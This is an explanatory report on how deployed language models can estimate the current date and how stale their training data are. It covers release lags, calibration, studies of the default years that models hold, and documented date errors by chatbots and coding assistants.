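# How AI systems should reason about elapsed deployment time and training-data staleness

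## What a deployed model can know about the date

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build the model from text that ends on a particular date, and people then use it for months or years afterward, usually without giving it a clock. The model therefore relies on information that stops at some point in the past, and it cannot determine from that information alone how long ago that was. The length of this gap matters for answers that depend on the date, such as a person's age, the newest version of a piece of software, or the name of a head of government.

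### From training to retirement

Most of what a model knows comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from general text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model learning to complete the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random. Training then slightly adjusts its weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, so that likely words get higher probabilities. Over a vast amount of text, the weights come to reflect the patterns in it. According to OpenAI, the model keeps no copies of the sentences, so it has no dated archive to consult.

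Fine-tuning comes next: further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes this order of events. Anthropic first trained the model on public web pages, other datasets and text written by other models, and afterwards fine-tuned it to behave as an assistant. The company gives June 2026 as the training cutoff, the date on which the training data end. (The date up to which a model in fact knows a subject well, its effective cutoff, is often earlier.)

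After training, the developer stops changing the weights and releases the model. *TFGN*, a 2026 paper on how to continue training models without erasing what they have learned, states that every leading model now in service is frozen at its last training checkpoint, meaning the last saved copy of its weights. Answering a question uses the weights but does not alter them, so they are the same on the last day of service as on the first.

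Developers train a model again when they want newer knowledge in its weights. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes these updates as made centrally by the provider every few weeks to months, not after each conversation. To estimate the date, it is best to treat an updated model as a new one with its own training cutoff.

On Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, "deprecated" means that a model still works but the company no longer recommends it, and "retired" means that requests to it fail. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* notes that the company has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. The timing varies widely, though, and the small model Claude 3 Haiku stayed available for more than two years.

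A model may be used even after it is retired. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again. Researchers also run old models whose weights anyone can download. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) tested several whose training data end in September 2020. A model therefore cannot be sure that it is being used within a year or two of its release.

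### Three lengths of time

A model that isn't given the date has three durations to estimate. The staleness gap runs from the end of the training data to the moment the model is answering. The elapsed deployment time runs from the model's release to that same moment. The third is the time between the first and latest messages in a conversation.

An invented timeline shows how the staleness gap and the elapsed deployment time fit together.

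| Date | Event | Elapsed deployment time | Staleness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Training data end | not yet released | 0 |
| 1 January 2026 | Release | 0 | 6 months |
| 1 October 2026 | A user asks a question | 9 months | 15 months |
| 30 June 2027 | Retirement | 18 months | 24 months |

The six months between the end of the data and the release are the release lag, and the relation is simple addition:

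staleness gap = release lag + elapsed deployment time

On 1 October 2026 the staleness gap is 6 + 9 = 15 months. The gap and the time since release both grow by one day per day, so the difference between them stays at six months. The service period is the 18 months from release to retirement. A model that takes the end of its data to be the present assumes a staleness gap of zero, which is wrong throughout its public use because the gap is already six months at release.

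These figures differ a good deal between models. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, about two months after the end of its training data. Anthropic plans to keep the model in service until at least 1 September 2027, when its staleness gap will be about 14 months. For Claude 3 Haiku, *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of where models' training data end, lists a developer's cutoff of August 2023 and a release on 13 March 2024. When Anthropic retired the model on 20 April 2026, its elapsed deployment time was 25 months and its staleness gap was nearly 32. A model can know its predecessors' release lags, but its training data end before its own release, so it has to guess its own lag unless someone supplies it.

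Tracking time within a conversation is a separate problem. A message sent ten seconds after the last one looks the same to the model as one sent days later, unless the software timestamps it. Users have asked ChatGPT to track how long a chat has lasted, and it seems to make up a duration, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It'll Take Another Year*.

### Weights, context and tools

A deployed model can estimate the date only from its weights and its context, which is all the text it receives for one answer, including instructions, messages, documents and tool results. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The model has the distant past in its weights and the immediate present in its context, but nothing from the period between. The comparison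 works well for dates, though it slightly overstates what the model can know, because a patient can see in a mirror that years have passed, while a model's weights do not change with time.

No copy of the model tracks how many days have passed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, notes that Claude can lack lasting memory and can run as many instances at once. Without some record in the context, the model starts its millionth conversation with the same information as its first.

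A deployed model gets information newer than its training data through its context. Developers usually begin the context with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user may never see, and they can include the date and recent news there. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 about a suspension of access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, after the end of Opus 5's training data. According to the passage, Claude knows of these events "only from this notice", and things may have changed since. Text in the context can also be stale, because the model may receive it some time after it was written.

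Tools are programs that a model can call on, such as a web search or a clock, and their results are added to the context as text. In Slashdot's *Why Can't ChatGPT Tell Time?* (2025), a summary of a report by The Verge, the AI specialist Yervant Kulbashian likens a language model to a castaway with plenty of books but no watch. Giving a model access to a clock is not hard, but every reading takes up some of its limited context.

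Many assistants now have a "memory" of past conversations, but it usually doesn't change the model's weights. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software saves summaries and puts them back into the context later. The paper also measured how well a small model could answer questions about long software projects as these summaries accumulated. The model got 90.1% of the questions right with the whole original conversation in its context, 43.2% after one round of summary and new work, and 36.8% after three rounds. The paper did not test dates in particular, but a summary can easily drop a date that a user mentioned once in passing.

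Dennis and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on each project's conversations, which brought the figure to 80.4%. They propose doing this every night. If providers did this, a model's weights would change during deployment, but for now the large platforms keep them fixed.

### Why the year is a matter of estimation

Suppose one user asks the invented model "what year is it?" on 1 February 2026, and another asks the same question on 1 February 2027. Neither context contains any clue to the date. Because the weights and text are identical, the model assigns the same probabilities to the same answers on both days. No single year can be correct both times, however capable the model is, so the best it can do is spread its confidence sensibly over the years in which someone might be asking.

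Models do spread probability across possible years, even when their replies name only one. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two small fine-tuned models for the current year in ten different wordings. Both answered 2023 every time, but the average probability behind that answer was only 60% in one model and about 53% in the other. When the context includes a date, the model only has to read it. A small model that the researchers fine-tuned with the year in its system prompt named the given year in 94.6% of 351 trials.

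Judging a spread of confidence takes a different standard from judging a single answer. Part of that standard is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are true. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of a hundred statements, about 70 should be true. If only 40 are, the model is overconfident.

The invented model is in service for 18 months, twelve in 2026 and six in 2027. If users ask it for the year equally often in each month, and it always gives 2026 a probability of two-thirds and 2027 a probability of one-third, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole service period. But this doesn't make its answer reliable on a particular day. If it answers with the more likely year, everyone who asks in March 2027 gets a wrong answer.

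The logarithmic score puts a number on how good the probabilities were. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model placed on the true answer. Certainty in the truth scores 0, and everything else scores below that. Here are three ways the model might divide its confidence:

| Probability on 2025 / 2026 / 2027 | Score when it is 2026 | Score when it is 2027 | Average over service |
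|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 67% / 33% | −0.41 | −1.10 | −0.64 |
| 0 / 95% / 5% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −1.03 |
| 90% / 9% / 1% | −2.41 | −4.61 | −3.14 |

The middle row has the best results throughout 2026, but over the next six months it loses more than it gained that year. The bottom row, which is the worst by far, shows a model that treats the end of its training data as the present.

The calibrated row scores highest because the average score peaks when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Let q be the share of questions that arrive in 2026 and p the probability the model puts on that year, with the rest on 2027. The average score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only where p = q. A model therefore can't improve its average by expressing more or less confidence than its information supports, but it can by getting more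 information. With a reliable date in the context, it could put 99% on the right year every time, and its average would rise to −0.01.

The score heavily penalizes near-certainty in something false, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability of the truth approaches zero. Dennis and colleagues ran into this while training their model. The score with its sign reversed is a standard measure of error in training, and the average error over all tokens (the pieces of text a model predicts) roughly doubled late in training, even though predictions of the typical token were improving. A small fraction of tokens, to which the model gave almost no probability, raised the average. Those misses hardly mattered in their case, since a different wording of a correct answer was good enough. Such a miss matters more when the model is predicting the year, because someone who needs to know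 that it is 2027 has no use for a nearby year.

### What goes wrong

Some of the errors show up in simple arithmetic. If a model assumes it is still June 2025 when a user asks in October 2026 how old someone born in May 1990 is, it will answer 35 instead of 36. The same mistake can lead it to treat an expired passport as valid.

Outdated advice is hard to spot because it was once correct. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.5, which is due to stay in service until 22 January 2027. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026. A programmer who asks Opus 4.5 for help in the autumn of 2026 could well get code that looks fine but fails on every request, because it calls Sonnet 4, which was still current when the training data ended.

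A model may also deny events that have happened, or reject the current date, as Google's Gemini 3 did with the year 2025. On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, WIRED journalists asked several chatbots about it, and *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* records the replies. ChatGPT, whose training data ended about fifteen months earlier, in September 2024, answered "That didn't happen". Claude first said it had no information about the capture, but then searched the web and gave a correct summary.

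Two days later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched and answered correctly. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), published in the Columbia Journalism Review, argues that stale data therefore cannot explain the earlier error. Anyone is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault was in the decision whether to search. That seems right but incomplete, because the decision to search should itself depend on an estimate of the staleness gap. The weights would contain no trace of a capture of Maduro after September 2024 whether or not it had happened, so the missing record was no evidence against the report. A system that allowed for fifteen months of unseen news would have had good reason to search before answering.

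## How training gives a model a default year

People wrote a model's training text over many years, each treating the time of writing as the present. A page from early 2012 describes the London Olympics as upcoming, while a page from 2019 describes them as past. Nothing in the data marks any of these times as the current one. Even so, an assistant with no clue to the date will usually name a year if someone asks what year it is, and the year it names is its default year.

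The most direct evidence about where a model's default year comes from is the August 2026 study by van Adrichem and colleagues. They found that a model picks up two versions of the present year at different stages of training. General text sets the year that shows in the model's verb tenses, and fine-tuning sets the year it gives when asked. In a finished assistant the two usually agree to within about a year, so the difference is easy to miss until someone tries to change the date.

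### The year in the verb tenses

The first probe never asks for the date. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the next word. Anyone writing after 1960 would continue with "was" or "were". They then put other years in place of 1960, up to 2050, and watched for the point where the past tense gives way. They counted "is", "are" and "will" together, because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events ("In 2025 there is an election scheduled"). The associative year is the point where the balance tips:

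associative year = the first year y for which P(was, were) < P(is, are, will) after "In y there"

Suppose a model gives the past tense a 70% probability after "In 2021 there", 55% after "In 2022 there" and 30% after "In 2023 there", and that nearly all the remaining probability goes to the present and future forms. Its associative year is then 2023. On average, the five verbs accounted for more than 90% of the probability in every model, so other continuations hardly affect the measure.

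The study covered 13 base models, which have been pre-trained but not fine-tuned. Their associative years missed the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. Estimates from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text from a given date, were off by 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the tense probe's average error to 0.75 years. OLMo2-7B accounted for more than half of that error because it switched tense at January 2029, although its training data end in December 2023. The other twelve models missed by less than five months on average.

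In most of the 13 models, the tenses lag behind even the training cutoff. Eight models switched tenses a year or two too early, four switched in the right year, and only OLMo2-7B switched late. Three Llama models with data up to December 2023, for example, switched at 2022.

Six other openings, including the unusual "In the magic show in 2015, there magically", gave a similar shift, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase. The researchers also tried twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2021", each with "was" and with "is". In six models, the probabilities of both versions rose toward the training cutoff and dropped sharply there. This confirms that the models' predictions reflect where their training data stop, but it is weaker evidence about tense, since both tenses fell together.

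To find out where the associative year comes from, van Adrichem and colleagues studied OLMo2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. OLMo2 is pre-trained first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, better-curated mix. The researchers counted verb tenses in samples of both. Their strict count included only the exact words "In [year] there" followed by a verb, while their loose count included any sentence containing a year and one of the verbs. They then found the year at which each count shifts from past to present tense, as they had for the models.

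| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Strict count of the data | 2020 | 2024 |
| Loose count of the data | 2017 | 2023 |

In all four cases, the models' associative year moved forward when the data changed. It stayed fairly steady between those changes and persisted through fine-tuning. The timing of the shifts is good evidence that the data caused them, although nobody ran the decisive test of retraining a model on general text with altered dates.

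### The year a model gives when asked

In the second probe, base models completed ten unfinished texts such as "Today, the year is", and fine-tuned models responded to ten instructions such as "As of today, what is the year?". The declarative year is the average of the ten answers, rounded to a whole year. It directly measures the default year of an assistant with no date in its context.

Base models hardly have a default year. At the end of pre-training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model put only about 6% probability on each answer. OLMo2-7B's averaged 2016. Both models have data up to 2023, and their verb tenses switched at 2023 and 2024, so they had learned where the data end but didn't give that year when prompted for one. A base model continues documents, and a document that begins "Write a story. Story: The year is" could be set at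 any time.

Fine-tuning changed this immediately, and both models then consistently answered 2023, as mentioned in the previous section. Later stages of training barely affected that answer.

Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions and also exposes it to the years in its examples, and either could explain the change. To separate the two effects, Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B again after deleting every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the set. The resulting model answered 2021 to all nine prompts that drew a year from it, while a control model fine-tuned on the full set answered 2023. The model trained without years was also much less confident, at 19% compared with 47.5% for the control. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to produce a settled year, presumably one drawn from pre-training. The years in the examples made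 that year later and accounted for much of the model's confidence.

Next they kept every example but shifted all the four-digit numbers by the same amount. They made eight models this way, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The declarative year followed the shift exactly in seven of them and was one year off in the eighth. The model with the 200-year shift gave the current year as 2223.

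This is the strongest causal result in the study, because the researchers changed one thing and the model's answer changed too. It also suggests that a developer who reuses example conversations from 2023 to train a model whose general text runs to 2025 could well end up with an assistant that gives the year as 2023, even if it knows a lot about 2025.

### Inside the model

The two numbers could agree because they have the same source, so the researchers looked at how OLMo2-7B arrives at each. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. A direction is a weighted combination of those numbers that gives a single value. The researchers asked whether one such value links year to tense.

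The researchers tested whether a direction in the model's activations links the year to verb tense. Given the inputs "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there", for example, they would copy the value along a candidate direction from the second run into the first and leave everything else unchanged. If that direction links year to tense, the model should now continue the 1960 sentence with "is" or "will". They searched for a suitable direction using 20,480 pairs of sentences with years from 1000 to 4000, and checked it on 1,024 other pairs. They found one at the last token of the year, through most of the middle of the model (layers 4 to 22).

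The control experiments make this fairly convincing. Transplants along a random direction gave the intended tense in 14% of cases, which is the share of pairs where the tense was supposed to stay the same. The search found nothing in a model with random weights. Transplants from phrases without a year, such as "In Amsterdam there", mostly failed. Transplants from sums, such as the 1789 in "999 − 1 + 1789 is", worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers but not in later ones. The early layers seem to respond to anything that looks like a year, while the later layers seem to respond only to actual dates.

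The researchers found no comparable result for the declarative year. They switched off parts of five layers at a time, at one token, and measured how much the model's answer changed. They used four wordings: "What is the current year?", "Current year:", "What is the date today?" and "Date today:". The layers and tokens that mattered differed from one wording to the next. Often the most important token was the first one in the prompt, probably because models tend to direct a lot of attention there regardless of its meaning. When the researchers ran the same test on the tense task, the effects were concentrated on the year itself in the early layers and on the final word in the late ones.

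So the tense link has an identifiable mechanism, but the stated year may not have a single one. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because van Adrichem and colleagues searched for a direction only for the tenses. Switching off layers is a less precise method and could have missed a shared pathway for the stated year.

### Three ways to move the clock

If the two years have different sources, changing one might not change the other. The researchers tried to change both in versions of OLMo2-1B using three methods. The simplest was a system prompt with the sentence "The current year is" and a target year. The second was the year-shifted fine-tuning described above. The third was weight editing, which makes a small calculated change to selected weights to rewrite particular associations without changing others. They used one editing technique for the stated year and another for the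 links between years and tenses.

Each cell below gives the year the model stated, followed by the year at which its tenses switched.

| Target year | Year in system prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Editing the stated year | Editing the tense links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
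| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Prompting was tested most widely, with every target year from 1900 to 2250. The model's stated year matched the target in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its tense year, the year at which its tenses switched, matched in only 1.7%. The tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the system prompt. Reading the date from the context is also partly a learned skill. This model had seen a sentence giving the year throughout its fine-tuning, while the control model, without that practice, stated the target year in 50.7% of cases and missed by almost seven years on average.

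Year-shifted fine-tuning muddled the tenses rather than moving them to a new date, although it appears to do better in the table, where the model with a target of 2041 switched tense at 2040. The researchers also scored each model's tense probabilities over the whole range of years, using the logarithmic score from the previous section with its sign reversed, so that higher is worse. The model shifted to 2041 scored 1.24 and another shifted to 2058 scored 1.52, both worse than the 0.69 that a model would score by always giving the past and the future 50% each.

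Weight editing was the only method that moved the tenses cleanly. It brought the tense switch within six years of the target in all eight cases, with scores of 0.10 or better. The stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023 throughout, and editing the stated year likewise did not change the tenses. The researchers conclude that no existing method updates both at once, but they don't report trying both edits in the same model, which seems the obvious test.

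They repeated the prompting test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. Sizes are in billions of weights, and each percentage is the share of the 351 target years that the model matched exactly.

| Model | Size | Stated year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 29.6% | 25.6% |
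| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8 | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2 | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27 | 100% | 53.3% |

These results are less clear than those for OLMo2. In two of the models, the tenses followed the prompt more often than the stated year did, slightly in one and clearly in the other. The low figures for the stated year may exaggerate the failure, because that year is an average of ten answers, and one answer that is off by ten years is enough to prevent an exact match. No model's tenses followed the prompt reliably, but the largest Qwen model's figure of 53.3% is far above 1.7%, so it would be rash to assume that the tenses of every larger model fail to follow the prompt.

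### A belief about the present or a habit of language

The evidence mostly suggests that the associative year reflects a compact linguistic rule for choosing tenses, rather than a belief about the date beneath the answer the model has learned to give. A simple count of phrases in the training data reproduces the switch between tenses quite well, and a table of counts has no beliefs. The rule is more than a set of memorized phrases, though, since one direction handles years as remote as 1000 and 4000, many of which can hardly ever appear between "In" and "there" in real text.

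The test also leaves room for doubt. Someone who knows it is 2026 might still guess "will" as the most likely next word after "In 2024 there" on a scrap of paper, because the paper could be old. A model that continues text often has the same uncertainty about when the text was written. Van Adrichem and colleagues reworded the test as an instruction for the fine-tuned models, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

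A belief about the present should show up in more than one kind of behavior. The researchers tested the two OLMo2 models, before and after fine-tuning, and didn't find it in their factual knowledge. One experiment replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after the models' training data ends, but the past tense still dominated, as it did for all 29 events. The other experiment asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. The fine-tuned models declined to answer more than half the time and gave the current answer 25% of the time.

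An earlier study, *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024), found similar behavior in a bigger model. The researchers collected about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Llama 2's answers best matched the facts of 2019, although its training data run to September 2022. Fine-tuning it on questions with answers from a chosen recent year, without mentioning any date, improved its score on the facts of 2022 by up to 62% and worked better than naming the year in the prompt. The model already had the newer facts in its weights but didn't use them by default. The year that a model's answers reflect can therefore differ from both the year its verb tenses imply and the year it states.

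Even large assistants sometimes fail to connect a question to the present. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes informal tests on models including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. One model replied "Yes" when asked for a one-word answer to whether any mammoths were still alive in December. A person would take "December" to mean the most recent one. The model seems to have taken it to mean any December in history, a reading that requires no assumption about the current date.

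The associative year therefore seems better described as a habit than a belief. The declarative year isn't much closer to a belief, since an edit can change it by 200 years without changing the tenses the model uses. So a developer can't tell whether a model has taken in the date just by asking it what year it is. The model may give the right year and still write about last spring's election as a future event.

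It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the assistants people use most. The fine-tuning and editing experiments used a model with about one billion weights, the search for a direction used one with seven billion, and no model in the study had more than 27 billion. Large models may also generalize more broadly from the same fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training on archaic bird names gave GPT-4.1 a broad 19th-century persona, with a much weaker effect in an open-weight model and no significant effect in the small Qwen3-8B. If the same is true of years, fine-tuning a large model on shifted dates might also change the tenses it uses, which didn't happen with OLMo2-1B.

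Larger models can also reason their way to a date. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, a software vendor's demonstration, five of ten models gave the year as 2024, three as 2026 and two as 2025. Some that chose 2026 cited a timestamp in their context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a large Qwen model inferred 2025 from their training cutoffs and the usual timing of releases. One informal round is weak evidence, but these reasoned answers differ from the reflexive ones that the declarative probe measures in small models.

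### Old years in searches

Programmers see default years when a coding assistant searches the web. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?*, a May 2025 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its queries, as in "supabase cli macos homebrew 2024". Telling the model the date seemed to help. Another user reported the same behavior that October in *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* (2025). In March 2026, according to *Cursor not aware about the date when thinking* (2026), Cursor's own model, Composer 1.5, was still adding "2024" to a search for documentation, though that year was two years out of date. Such queries tend to return old pages, which can then seem to confirm that the old year is the current one.

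A model's default year can also lead it to make wrong edits to files. A user in the undated thread *Make Composer aware of today's date* complained that Composer sometimes tried to "fix" dates it treated as being in the future.

When a model adds an outdated year to its searches, a default year from training may be the cause, but there are other possible explanations. Example searches in the fine-tuning data may have ended in "2024", in which case the model is copying a pattern without relying on any notion of the present. Instructions can also cause this. The developers of chat-ui, the software behind a chat service from the AI company Hugging Face, traced outdated search ranges to their own prompt. They had told models to use the actual year for past events, "not today's year", and models took this as a ban on the current year, as the developers explain in *Fix MCP search tools using outdated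 dates in date-range parameters*.

Cursor's staff had trouble telling such causes apart. In February 2026, the assistant told users the year was 2025, and one user got a license file with the wrong year. In *Today is the Wrong Year* (2026), staff first blamed the date Cursor was inserting into the context. Later they called the problem "quite baked into the model itself" and said that changes to the system prompt had had mixed results. In June a user got the answer "Sunday, June 14, 2025", a date that doesn't exist, because June 14 was a Saturday in 2025 and a Sunday in 2026. Cursor replied in *Incorrect year in agent system context (user_info)* (2026) that the context had contained the correct date and the model had occasionally fallen back on its training year. If so, the model copied the weekday from the context and took the year from its weights. That would be an example of a default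 year overriding a correct date in the context, but it relies on Cursor's account of what the context contained.

### The "next year" mistakes

In January 2026, Futurism (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, denied that 2027 was next year. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake but corrected themselves a moment later, and Gemini 3 answered correctly. A default year of 2025 would explain the error, since 2027 is two years after 2025. It would also explain another AI Overview from that month, which said that 2026 was still "next year" (Firstpost, *‘2026 is next year’*, 2026). In December 2025, kjhughes (*Is 2026 Next Year?*, 2025) started a discussion on the forum Hacker News, where other users posted replies from Google and ChatGPT denying that 2026 was next year. A default year of 2024 would explain those replies.

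A default year one behind the calendar fits all of these replies, but most of them also gave the current year correctly. Claude gave the full date, Thursday, January 15, 2026, right after its wrong "No". A model that begins with "No" has answered before doing any arithmetic, and the rest of its reply may only justify that first word. On the feedback forum of the search engine Kagi, bryan (2025), in *Is 2026 next year?*, suggested that models should think out loud before answering yes-or-no questions, which would help whether the cause is the default year or the early answer. The AI Overview that Futurism quoted also gave next year as 2028 and the year after that as 2027. This is wrong whatever the current date is, so at least part of the error was in the arithmetic.

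## Why a model may misplace the end of its training data

Most of the text in a model's training data is older than its training cutoff. A model with data up to 2023 may therefore know the tax rules of 2022 better than those of 2023. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example and defines a model's effective cutoff for a given source in its training data as the date of the version of that source that best matches what the model knows. The effective cutoff is usually earlier than the training cutoff, though fine-tuning can move it later.

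### Dating what a model knows

Cheng and colleagues worked mainly with documents that change over time. They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a copy of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. Then they measured how well various models predicted the first 512 tokens of each copy, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each actual token

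A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity means better prediction. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia were trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text. Their lowest point was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajama's training data include a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but RedPajama's lowest point was in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles the researchers found in those data were versions from before 2023.

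Van Adrichem and colleagues found this method much less accurate on average than their verb-tense estimate. It was off by six months for each of the five models trained on the Pile, but by three to five years for the other eight. This comparison is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, because their method measures knowledge of Wikipedia and is scored here against the end of all the training data. Mid-2019 may well be the correct date for the version of Wikipedia reflected in the model, even though it is a poor guess at when RedPajama's data end.

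The method also needs the probabilities behind a model's output, which many commercial developers don't release. Cheng's team tried it on some closed models, but Marone told Ai2 in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team couldn't verify those results without the training data.

### Old pages and stray copies

Much of the text these models are trained on comes from Common Crawl, an organization that regularly copies a large part of the web. Each crawl collects whatever is online at the time, including pages that nobody has touched for years. The August 2026 crawl has 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion are at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Many of the other pages will be old, though some, such as a news site's front page, change every day.

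Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, estimated the ages of pages in C4, a dataset built from a single web crawl in April 2019, by checking when the Internet Archive first recorded each of a million addresses. About 92% dated from 2011 or later, with a long tail of pages 10 to 20 years old. The true ages are probably somewhat greater, because the Archive often finds a page months after it appears.

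Old pages in a web crawl also contain old news. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) includes word counts from a sample of a crawl made in late 2021, when Joe Biden had been president for about ten months. "Obama" appeared more often than "Biden", 8,697 times to 8,232.

Duplicated text makes a model more likely to misplace the end of its training data. Developers try to remove repeated text, but their filters can miss copies that differ in small ways. Cheng and colleagues found pairs of pages in C4 that differed only in spacing, and exact duplicates in RedPajama. The developers of FalconRW excluded Wikipedia's own site from the model's training data, but copies of Wikipedia articles got in through other sites. The model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was around January 2020, although its web data run to February 2023.

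Removing duplicates from training data can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design. Deduplication removed the extra copies from the training data for one version of Pythia, and that version's effective cutoff was earlier because old web copies made up more of its Wikipedia text.

### Thin coverage of recent months

Even a perfectly clean collection would have less text about its last few months than about earlier periods, because people keep writing about events for years. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) shows this in a collection of disaster reports. Only 67 of the dated documents came out before 2000, but 778 of the dated event records, or 22.3%, concern disasters before 2000. A model trained on the reports available in 1999 would have missed most of that material. (The collection isn't typical of the web,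 and over a third of its documents have no usable date.)

The delay depends on the kind of text. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify about 500 samples of text from Wikipedia and BBC News. It labeled 97.83% of the Wikipedia text as historical, but only 8.14% of the BBC text. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted years in the phrase "In [year]" in OLMo2's pre-training data, which runs to December 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

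A model may place the end of its training data too early because people keep writing about events long after they happen. Suppose, for illustration, that t months after an event, people have written a fraction 1 − e^(−t/12) of all the text they will ever write about it. The model's data then contain 63% of the eventual text about events a year before the end of the data, 39% for events six months before, and 8% for events one month before. If the model assumes its data end where coverage falls below half, its estimate will be 12 ln 2, or about eight, months too early.

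Models become less accurate about events near the end of their training data. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested models on 31,510 questions generated from daily news between 2020 and 2024. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined gradually in the months before their cutoffs, which the researchers attribute to a lack of recent news in the training data. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% per year before its cutoff and 19% per year after it.

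Thin coverage of the final months can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 in all the models, whatever their cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suggest that widely used datasets contain an unusual amount of text up to that date, and that many websites blocked crawlers after ChatGPT became popular. If so, coverage of recent years could stay thin even in data collected much later.

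### Fine-tuning data from after the cutoff

Developers may collect example conversations and user ratings after assembling the main body of pre-training text. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a published cutoff may cover only pre-training, so a model can learn about later events from this newer material.

Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a published cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Biden met the Chinese president Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no record of a meeting. When the system prompt said its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have had this knowledge all along, or it may have guessed, since Paleka and colleagues note that in October newspapers were already discussing a possible November visit.

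### Finding the drop in accuracy

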